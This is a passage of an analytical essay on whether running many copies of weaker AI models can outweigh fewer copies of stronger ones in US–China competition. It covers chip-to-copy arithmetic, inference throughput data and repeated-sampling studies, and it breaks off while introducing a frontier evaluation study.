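# Compute against model quality in AI competition: when many small models beat a few strong ones

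## The claim that compute counts for more than model quality

Countries and companies that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) compete on at least two things, the quality of their models and the computing power they have to run them. Suppose two sides have equally good models, but one has ten times as many chips. The models would tie in a head-to-head test, but the side with more chips could run about ten times as many instances of its model. Some analysts argue that this matters more than a small difference in model quality. How much does running ten times as many instances help, and how much worse could a model be before having more instances no longer made up for it?

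Compute is the processing capacity, mostly AI chips, available to train and run AI models. In training, computers adjust the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model produces useful output. Running the trained model is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word, and every token takes some computation, so inference uses chip time for as long as anyone uses the model. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, lists other uses for the same chips, including running research experiments, producing artificial training data and refining models after the main training run.

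After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. The developer can load that file onto as many chips as it owns or rents, and each running instance that works on its own task is called a copy. Another copy needs more chips but no further training, whereas another human employee needs their own schooling. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, the model is called an open-weight model.

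Model quality means how hard a task one copy of a model can do, and how reliably, within a given token budget (the number of tokens it may use on the task). The definition fixes the budget because a developer can often get better answers from the same model by letting it write more before it answers. That improvement comes from extra compute, since the weights have not changed.

### Heim's argument

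Lennart Heim, who then led work on compute at RAND, a US research institute, argued that compute counts for more than model quality in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025). Three months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model close enough to its American rivals that industry watchers spoke of a "Sputnik moment". Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year, but he argued that this would matter less than people feared.

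Heim starts by observing that one leading model takes up only a small part of a country's chips. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build in volume or try out many other products, and its unit costs stay high because it spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales. He notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, the most capable models of their day. A country short of chips can therefore give one high-priority project what it needs and match its rival's best model. But the shortage limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how widely they can deploy them.

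Later figures support this part of the argument. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It put OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2023. Heim estimates that China gained the equivalent of about 1 million H100s from a single breach of US export controls, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made some 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company. On paper, that breach gave China more than half as much compute as OpenAI had for all its activities, of which training a flagship model is only one.

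*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reached a similar result by comparing shares of compute. It estimated that the US had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a fivefold gap, yet it forecast that China would lag by only three to six months. The American chips are spread among many owners: Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10%. If China gathered 10 of its 15 percentage points into one national project while the leading American project held 15 to 20%, the American project would have only one and a half to two times as much compute. Heim looks at the national total, but AI Futures Project looks at the compute that a single project can concentrate, since that drives the quality of the best model.

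Heim argues that a compute-poor country may not be able to keep up indefinitely. Leading training runs used two chips in 2012 and hundreds of thousands in 2025. If that growth continues, training a flagship model may eventually take more chips than such a country can assemble. He estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and that its cluster would use more energy and be harder to engineer.

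The rest of Heim's argument concerns the chips that are not training a flagship model. He compares AI systems to "virtual employees". Each one needs compute to run, so the number an economy can run depends directly on its compute. With roughly ten times China's capacity, he writes, the US can run proportionally more of them in fields such as drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research itself. He expects this advantage to compound as the extra productivity and innovation add to national power. He concludes that the true measure of AI leadership "might" lie in deploying and integrating AI at scale.

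His own figures show a gap smaller than "10 times". A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a republication of the same essay, gives the US 77% of total compute in 2025 and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

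Inferring the number of virtual employees from the number of chips also requires assumptions. The RAND chart combines compute for research, training and deployment, but virtual employees run only on chips that perform inference. The ratio of employees matches the ratio of chips if both countries divide their compute in a similar way, as the chart presents them, and if each employee takes the same amount of compute in both countries. Ten times as many employees can do ten times as much work if there are ten times as many separate jobs to do, but the gain could be much smaller if they all work on the same few problems or wait for the same laboratory to run an experiment.

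IAPS makes a broader claim for compute, likening it to oil and steel production capacity because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful to both economies and armies. It suggests that compute may become directly convertible into many kinds of cognitive labour in the coming decades. It also responds to John Villasenor, who wrote for the Brookings Institution that "scarcity fosters innovation". He argues that US controls push Chinese companies towards efficient training methods, and that once China makes its own leading chips it will have both the methods and the capacity. IAPS grants that the controls have had this effect on some companies, but replies that developers with plenty of chips also use efficient methods, to train larger models and serve more users at lower prices. It adds that if scarcity were an advantage overall, companies would be selling off their chips. This is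 a good argument against the idea that less compute is better, but it doesn't show how much extra compute matters compared with a better model.

### Two questions in one

Debates about AI competition often merge two questions. One is whether more copies win when both sides have comparable models. The other is whether many copies of a weaker model beat fewer copies of a stronger one. Heim's argument is about comparable models, and it does not imply that more copies can make up for a worse model.

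If the larger side runs *N* copies that each finish an amount of work *w* in a day, and the other side runs *M* copies that each finish *v*, their daily totals on work that divides neatly into independent jobs are *N* × *w* and *M* × *v*. When the models are comparable, *w* equals *v*, so a side with ten times the copies does ten times the work. If that side has the weaker model, it still comes out ahead as long as each of its copies does more than a tenth of what a stronger copy does. But on a job the weaker model cannot do at all, *w* is zero, and so is *N* × *w*, however large *N* is. The larger side therefore risks little more than paying for copies that add nothing when the models are comparable, but with a weaker model it can lose outright to a handful of better copies.

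Observers disagree about whether Chinese and American models are comparable, and Heim's forecast of parity has held up only partly. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Nikita Ostrovsky, 2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese language models had lagged American ones by seven months on average. In that article, Heim said he would expect a bigger gap without distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The Associated Press article also quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile".

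Later that autumn the gap looked wider. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, while the leading American model scored 65. It added that the lag could reach nine months as the US tightens the rules on rented chips and American developers guard against distillation. A nine-month lag may not matter when drafting routine documents, but it may be decisive when looking for a flaw that only the newest models can find.

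This rivalry is a poor test of which advantage counts for more, because the country with more chips also has the better models. The trade-off between numbers and quality appears when each side has one of the advantages, as when a defender runs a great many copies of a cheap open-weight model against an attacker with a few copies of the best model available.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms that superintelligent machines could take. The distinction helps here, although he was writing about machines far more capable than people. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki has condensed versions of his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance,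 across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system (Leo and Pablo, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*).

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares the ways of being intelligent to the ways of being a good baker, who may make cakes faster, make more of them or make better ones. Using more chips to run extra copies of the same model creates a larger group, but each member is no more capable than before. Such a group does well on tasks that people can divide into parts and complete in parallel, though this requires communication between the parts and doesn't make any single part faster. The guide gives the example of looking up one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would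 find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement one another.

Groups of people benefit from variety because their members bring different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a model that share the same weights probably have less variety, though different instructions and randomness in their output add some.

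Bostrom explains quality by comparing humans with other animals, or humans who have a particular cognitive ability with humans who lack it. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, even if it were no better or faster at the things people already do. Adding more chimpanzees to a troop does not bring it closer to being able to draft a contract.

Readers of the guide argued over whether human history shows limits of this kind. One commenter observed that the world may now have 1,000 or 10,000 times as many composers as in the age of Mozart and Beethoven, with better training, yet it does not have 1,000 Mozarts. The same commenter claimed to have measured a 1,000- to 10,000-fold fall in significant advances per scientist between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, arguing that attention within a field is limited, so most of the extra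 work goes unnoticed. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and a researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each experiment there had been far harder than the one before. Someone else objected that the commenter had chosen places as examples because they had produced a genius.

The figures were one person's unpublished work, so they deserve little weight. Still, limited attention and a shortage of easy discoveries would both make results grow more slowly than headcount, and both could affect AI copies. Neither effect shows that there are tasks no number of copies could accomplish.

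Bostrom also allows that each of the three forms could eventually bring about the others. They therefore share the same indirect reach, although they differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks that each does especially well. For example, compute might lead to better model quality if it were used to run a large workforce of ordinary copies that did AI research.

### The rival positions

Supporters of model quality hold that copies of a weaker model can't solve some tasks, however many copies run or how often they try. If a proof or a cyberattack depends on an idea that the weaker model never produces, more attempts only add failures. Supporters of this view can accept everything Heim writes about comparable models and still deny that it matters when one model is much better. According to a 2026 report by the bank JPMorganChase, US strategy reflects this view by betting that frontier capability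 translates into an unassailable strategic advantage.

Others think chips and models both matter less than the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, splits up its work and checks its output, and the users and firms who have to find a use for the result. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, described Chinese policymakers and companies as more focused on efficient models, adoption and the integration of AI into the physical world. He traces this emphasis partly to a shortage of compute and capital, so it may reflect these shortages as much as a judgement about what wins. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, disputes the popular inference from this emphasis that China is winning, and argues that many such claims mistake ambitions for achievements. Heim also wants AI integrated throughout the economy, but he treats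 compute as the limit on how far this can go.

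## How many copies a stock of chips can run

Heim treats a country's chips as a measure of how many virtual employees it can run. A short calculation converts chips into virtual employees, and the result depends on the model as well as the chips.

### From chips to copies

To produce a token, a chip multiplies numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights and adds up the results. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about two operations per weight. Many current models use only some of their weights, called the active parameters, for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two such models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284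 billion, 13 billion of them active. A token therefore takes about 98 billion operations with V4-Pro and 26 billion with V4-Flash.

The number of copies is then:

copies = (chips × operations per second × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. At 10% utilisation, a chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the chip produces 500 tokens a second, enough for 10 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A million such chips run 10 million copies.

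A rival with 100,000 chips could run only a million copies of the same model. With a model of 10 billion active parameters, each token would take a tenth of the operations, so the rival could also run 10 million copies. The two sides would then have equal numbers of copies, but the rival's tenfold disadvantage in chips would become a disadvantage in quality, because its copies would be of a much smaller model.

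Size is only a rough guide to quality. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4-Flash beat that of its older and larger V3.2 on most benchmarks, although V4-Flash has fewer active parameters. Size matters more between models of the same generation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash got results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it had a larger thinking budget, but it did worse on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The larger budget also reduces the compute saved by using the smaller model. V4-Flash needs a bit more than a quarter as many operations per token as V4-Pro, so it would use as much compute if it wrote about four times as many tokens to reach an answer.

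### Memory, batches and long inputs

The formula has a single number for utilisation, but utilisation depends heavily on how the operator uses the chips. A chip keeps the model's weights in memory and has to move them to its processors before it can calculate with them. The speed of this transfer is the chip's memory bandwidth. A model writes one token at a time, and the processors often sit idle while the weights are moved.

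Operators reduce the waiting by batching, which means processing tokens for many copies together so that one reading of the weights serves them all. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) gives a simple model in which each step takes as long as the slower of two tasks, moving the weights or doing the arithmetic. Moving the weights takes the same time regardless of the number of copies, whereas the arithmetic takes longer with each one. The two times are equal at a break-even batch size of *b* × *F* ÷ 2*β*, where *b* is the number of bytes per weight, *F* the chip's operations per second and *β* its memory bandwidth. For two-byte weights, that is about 295 copies on an H100. Adding a copy takes little extra time until the batch reaches that size, after which each further copy slows down the rest.

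AIMultiple, a technology research firm, measured how handling requests simultaneously affects the output of an H100 running gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The chip produced 237 tokens a second for one request and a total of 2,121 for sixteen at once. Each of the sixteen ran at a little over half the speed of a single request, but total output was about nine times higher. An operator with many simultaneous requests can therefore run more copies on each chip than one with few.

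Long inputs reduce the number of copies a stock of chips can run. Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole input and stores intermediate results in a KV cache. Each copy needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text, and the chip must reread it for every new token. The arithmetic that relates each token to earlier ones also grows with length, and the formula omits it because it counts only two operations per active parameter.

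Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. On a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, batching stopped helping at about 870 simultaneous users when each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and at about 130 users with 25,000 input tokens. Epoch AI then estimated that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, if they all ran this model, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. At 35 tokens a second per copy, which Epoch AI took as the slowest acceptable speed, the chips could run about 570 million copies with the shortest inputs or 14 million with the longest.

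That fortyfold drop probably overstates the problem for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as new, but an agent on a long task resends much of the same text at every step, and the operator can keep the cache for that text. Developers have also shrunk the cache. DeepSeek reports that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

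A model's active parameters largely determine the arithmetic, but all of its weights have to fit in memory, including the experts that a given token doesn't use. At half a byte per weight, V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes. A GB200 has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so an operator needs at least five of them to run one copy.

### Tokens per task and chips kept for other work

Two sides running the same number of copies may finish different amounts of work, because models differ in how many tokens they use on a task. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so each task occupies a copy for longer.

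In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for inference, running at 5 to 30% utilisation. It guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. It combined a calculation based on these figures with usage statistics to arrive at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. If people think at 380 words a minute, a person gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour, which would make the same chips equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI settled on a median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and said that this covers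 only the tasks current models can do. Because the range is so wide, a twofold or threefold difference in chips is weak evidence of which side gets more done, unless both sides run similar models on similar work.

A company also cannot devote all its chips to running copies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. The inference half already serves around a billion users. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. A company that moved its inference chips to a contest with a rival would have to turn customers away, so the formula gives an upper limit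 on the number of copies it could run.

### Measured throughput and prices in 2026

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs open-weight models on real hardware and publishes the results. Two of its pages allow a comparison of a large and a small model on the same chip, Nvidia's B200. *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* covers tests of the large model from June to August 2026, and *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* has results up to June for the small one, an OpenAI model with 120 billion total parameters. Both sets of tests used requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

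The published rates include both input and output tokens, and the model wrote only about a ninth of them. The copies column below is approximate and divides this output rate by the speed of each copy. The prices are the cost of the chip at $1.73 an hour, the rate for a large cloud company.

| Model | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second per chip | Approximate copies per chip | Cost per million tokens |
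|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 44,489 | 99 | $0.011 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 1,599 | 3.6 | $0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 2,742 | 4.1 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 1,905 | 2.1 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 150 | 702 | 0.5 | $0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 200 | 208 | 0.1 | $2.31 |

At 50 tokens a second per copy, a chip runs about 28 times as many copies of the small model as of V4 Pro. This overstates the difference, because V4 Pro's total throughput was higher at 75 tokens a second than at 50. Slower copies should allow larger batches and a higher total, but SemiAnalysis used different serving software for the two results. The faster setup also meets a requirement of 50 tokens a second, so a fairer throughput ratio is about 16.

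These rates also imply much lower utilisation than the 10% in the worked example. A chip of this generation can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second at four-bit precision, and V4 Pro used 2 to 3% of that even at its better setting. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.6 on a full rack implies about a third of peak, counting input tokens. An estimate of copies based on chip count alone could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

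A side that needs its answers quickly can also run far fewer copies on the same chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost of a token and the speed at which one copy can write, taking into account arithmetic, memory, and delays and limits in the network between chips. In the measurements for V4 Pro, one B200 supports about four copies at 75 tokens a second, but at 200 tokens a second each copy takes up about nine chips.

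On agentic coding work, the gap between large and small models looks narrower. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* put V4 Pro at $0.011 per million tokens on Nvidia's B300 chip and the smaller V4.1 Flash at $0.004, with each copy running at 50 tokens a second. Both prices are far below those for V4 Pro in the table, probably because most of the tokens are repeated text that the system has already cached. Such figures also go out of date within weeks. A later version of the page reported that the cost of running Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, had fallen by 81% on one type of rack since mid-September. Better serving software can multiply the number of copies that run on the same chips.

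Customers pay much more than the chips cost. In May 2026 Moonshot AI charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI charged about 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5.

### Small models on local machines

Counts of data-centre chips leave out laptops and phones, many of which can now run a small model. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues) argues that the United States should use these devices. It estimates that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators, and that these would add 30 to 40% to the country's inference capacity. In the proposed hybrid system, a router sends each query to a small model on the user's device if that model can handle it, and otherwise to a large model in a data centre.

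Their evidence comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that several of them also worked on. The study tested more than 20 models with at most 20 billion active parameters on about a million queries. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, and about 38,500 came from two standard tests of knowledge. For questions with a known answer, the researchers checked whether the model got it right. For chat, an AI judge compared the response with that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success.

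The best local model, gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3% of queries, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. The study's headline figure of 88.7% assumes that every query goes to the most suitable of the 20-odd models. Together, the local models handled over 93% of queries in creative fields and the humanities, but only about 60% in technical fields such as architecture and engineering.

The researchers then simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries, split between four small models on Apple laptop-class chips and Qwen3-235B on Nvidia H200s in a data centre. A perfect router would have sent 80.7% of the queries to the small models and cut energy use by 80.4% compared with sending every query to the large one. A router that was right 80% of the time saved 64.3% of the energy, 61.8% of the compute and 59% of the cost.

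The savings may be smaller in practice. The simulation sent queries that the router misjudged to the large model, but a real router may not detect that a small model has answered wrongly. The data centre processed only 16 requests per batch, and larger batches would have made it more efficient to begin with. The main results also cover single questions rather than long tasks, although an appendix tests some multi-step work.

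Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute most of the saving to the smaller models rather than to the local hardware. Data-centre chips were at least 1.4 times as efficient as local ones when running the same model, so a cloud company could get much of the benefit by running small models itself. Laptops have the advantage that people already own them and have them plugged in, which matters when a country can't build or power data centres fast enough. Laptops would be less useful in a contest that requires millions of copies to work on one problem, because they belong to millions of different people and can hold only small models.

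### Why chips that are poor for training still matter

Training a large model splits one calculation across thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow connections between them delay the whole run. Copies of a trained model run independently. Each group of chips only has to be large enough to hold the weights, and an operator can add more groups in other buildings or with older hardware.

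Inference can also run on chips with less processing speed. If a chip had a fifth of an H100's processing speed but the same memory bandwidth, its break-even point would be 59 copies instead of 295, according to the formula from Galanti and colleagues. It would generate tokens about as fast as the H100 in batches smaller than that, but would take about five times as long to process long inputs, because that step depends on processing speed.

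Dunnmon and colleagues think China's simplest option is to deploy huge numbers of less efficient chips and build enough power stations to run them. They describe a country's total AI output as intelligence per watt multiplied by the power it can use, which is the lower of what its chips can draw and what its grid can deliver. In their view, China has spare electricity but lacks chips, while the United States has the chips but struggles to connect them to the grid. Less efficient chips then let a country run more copies of a model only if it has spare power, because they use more electricity per token.

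Specialised inference hardware also appeals to companies that can buy the best training chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) reported that OpenAI and other leading developers were evaluating systems from Cerebras and Groq, which produce tokens very quickly for each user instead of serving the largest possible batches. Running queries on this hardware frees general-purpose chips for research and training. A country that can't obtain enough chips to train a leading model can still download an open-weight one and run it on whatever inference hardware it can buy or make.

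## When repeated attempts by a weak model match a strong one

An operator who chooses a smaller model can run more copies on the same chips and have them all attempt the same task. Whether this makes up for the model's lower quality depends on how often a single attempt succeeds, and on whether attempts fail by chance or because the model can't do the task. A verifier is a test, program, model or person that decides whether an answer is right. The calculation is simplest with a perfect verifier, one that never makes a mistake, because a single right answer among a thousand wrong ones is then enough.

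### The break-even number of attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. The model fails once with probability 1 − *p* and fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is its coverage, which researchers also write as pass@k:

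coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A weak model matches one attempt by a strong model when its coverage equals the strong model's chance of success. Solving for *k* gives the break-even number of attempts:

k = ln(1 − p_strong) ÷ ln(1 − p_weak)

If the strong model succeeds 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, the weak model needs about 4 attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once. If the weak model succeeds only 1% of the time, it needs about 91.

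Suppose an attempt by the weak model costs a tenth as much as one by the strong model. If the weak model succeeds 20% of the time, the four attempts it needs to roughly match the strong model cost less than half as much as one strong attempt. Ten weak attempts cost the same as one strong attempt and have an 89% chance of at least one success. If the weak model succeeds only 1% of the time, ten attempts have just under a 10% chance, and matching the strong model costs nine times as much as using it. The two models break even when the weak one succeeds about 8.8% of the time.

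More chips lower that threshold. A side with ten times its rival's compute and a model that needs a tenth of the compute per attempt can make 100 attempts for each of its rival's. Even a model with a 1% success rate per attempt then slightly outperforms the rival's model, with coverage of 63%.

The strong model can also try again. Each attempt multiplies a model's chance of failing every time by a constant factor, so if the strong model makes ten attempts, the weak one needs ten times as many as it needed to match one. With success rates of 60% and 20%, that means 41 attempts. Both models are then almost certain to succeed, so on a task that both can do, the strong model's advantage hardly matters once each side can make dozens of attempts.

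### Why average success rates mislead

The formula describes one task, but benchmarks usually report an average over many. A weak model that averages 20% might solve every task 20% of the time, or it might solve half the tasks 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average on a single attempt is the same in both cases, but repeated attempts can raise its score to 60% only in the first, because in the second it can never solve more than half the tasks.

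| Attempts per task | 20% on every task | 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 1% on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 4% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 10% |
| 91 | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The model in the third column cannot score above 50%, however many copies its owner runs, because its reach (the set of tasks it can solve given repeated attempts) is half the benchmark. The model in the last column scores far lower on a single attempt but overtakes it with enough attempts, because its reach covers every task.

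Real benchmarks mix easy, hard and impossible tasks. Extra attempts add little on tasks that a model nearly always solves and nothing on tasks it can't solve. So when success rates differ between tasks, coverage after two or more attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average rate. Someone who puts two benchmark scores into the break-even formula will underestimate how many attempts the weak model needs to match one attempt by the strong model.

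### Large Language Monkeys

AI developers used repeated attempts before anyone measured their effect systematically. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, kept improving with up to a million attempts per problem. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), made the idea widely known. Its title refers to the theorem that monkeys typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text. Similarly, a language model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would solve every task if it had unlimited attempts. In practice, the budget limits which tasks it can solve. A model that solves a task once in a billion attempts will almost certainly fail if the budget covers only a million.

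The study's best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems that users reported in open-source software. A model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% in a single attempt. The tests gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the problems, but leaving those out made little difference.

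The weaker model was also cheaper for a given result. In the same scaffold, an attempt cost less than a cent with the DeepSeek model, 13 cents with GPT-4o and 17 cents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude.

These figures also show how misleading an average can be. If the DeepSeek model had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, two attempts would have solved 29% and five would have solved 58%. It took five attempts to reach 29.6%. Those five attempts still cost less than one attempt by a rival, because each was 18 to 24 times cheaper. If each had been only three times cheaper, the five together would have cost more.

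*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the same attempts on 266 of the problems and found that the share left unsolved after *k* attempts falls roughly as *k* to the power −0.12. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore removes only about a quarter of the remaining failures, and halving them takes more than 300 times as many attempts. The model failed on 85.6% of these problems at the first attempt, so the rule predicts coverage of about 29% after five attempts and 56% after 250, very close to what Brown and colleagues measured. On this benchmark, a large advantage in compute keeps adding solved problems, but the number of attempts needed for each additional one rises rapidly.

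Brown and colleagues also tested smaller models on mathematics and competitive programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, solved 0.02% of programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. This is a 300-fold improvement, but if every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86%. The even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Some of that rise may be lucky guessing, because the researchers checked only the final answer, and a model with 10,000 tries can hit many short answers by chance. But they also read 105 correct solutions by the much larger Llama-3-8B to easier problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

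Within a family of models, the curves had a similar shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A smaller model's curve lay further to the right, so it needed a roughly constant multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. This is the best case for compute, because a fixed multiple of attempts makes up for the smaller model's lower quality. However, the pattern is approximate, and it breaks down where the smaller model never succeeds.

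### Failures that more attempts don't fix

In the same study, for example, eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters made 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem and solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained too little code. Running more copies could not have made up for the models' weakness, at least at any budget close to the one tested.

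*CurveShift* (2026) found a less extreme version of this when it compared older and newer models on hard problems. The older models solved 3.8% of the problems per attempt and only 7% in ten attempts. If their successes had been spread evenly across the problems, ten attempts would have solved 32%, more than the 27.6% that the newer models solved in one. But the older models mostly failed on the same problems every time, and the paper describes these failures as "systematic, not sampling noise". It tested no more than ten attempts, so it can't rule out that hundreds would have done better. The newer models also used more compute per attempt, and the paper couldn't calculate how much the extra compute cost.

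Recent small models have done better. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave Tmax-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and the frontier model GLM-5.2 up to 32 attempts at each task in two sets of command-line tasks, and checked each result with an automatic test. On one set, GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of tasks in a single attempt, while Tmax-9B solved 55.1% in one attempt and 84% within 32. On a harder set, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% within 32 attempts, about the same as the 62.3% GLM-5.2 solved in one. A side that can run 32 small copies for the price of one large copy would do better with the small model on the first set, but would gain nothing from it on the second.

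GLM-5.2 also improved with repeated attempts. After 32 attempts each, it led the small model on the first set by 92% to 84%. This was less than half its lead after one attempt, but the small model apparently still couldn't solve some tasks, or solved them too rarely to succeed in 32 attempts. A competitor with both the better model and plenty of chips would still win.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is not true when the aim is to find many different answers and the model keeps producing the same ones. *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators* (2026) asked three sizes of GPT-5.4 to propose chemical compositions for crystals with low formation energy, a sign of stability. After about 3,300 to 4,500 proposals, the mini version had produced more repeats than new low-energy compositions. The full-size model did much better than both smaller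 versions, which the paper attributes to its handling of long contexts. In this kind of search, a weaker model can stop producing new answers well before the available compute is used up.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An operator with spare tokens can make more attempts or longer ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied both in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

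The researchers tested the six models on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields). They added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Ten models had taken the first, a set of 71 puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Five had taken the second, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

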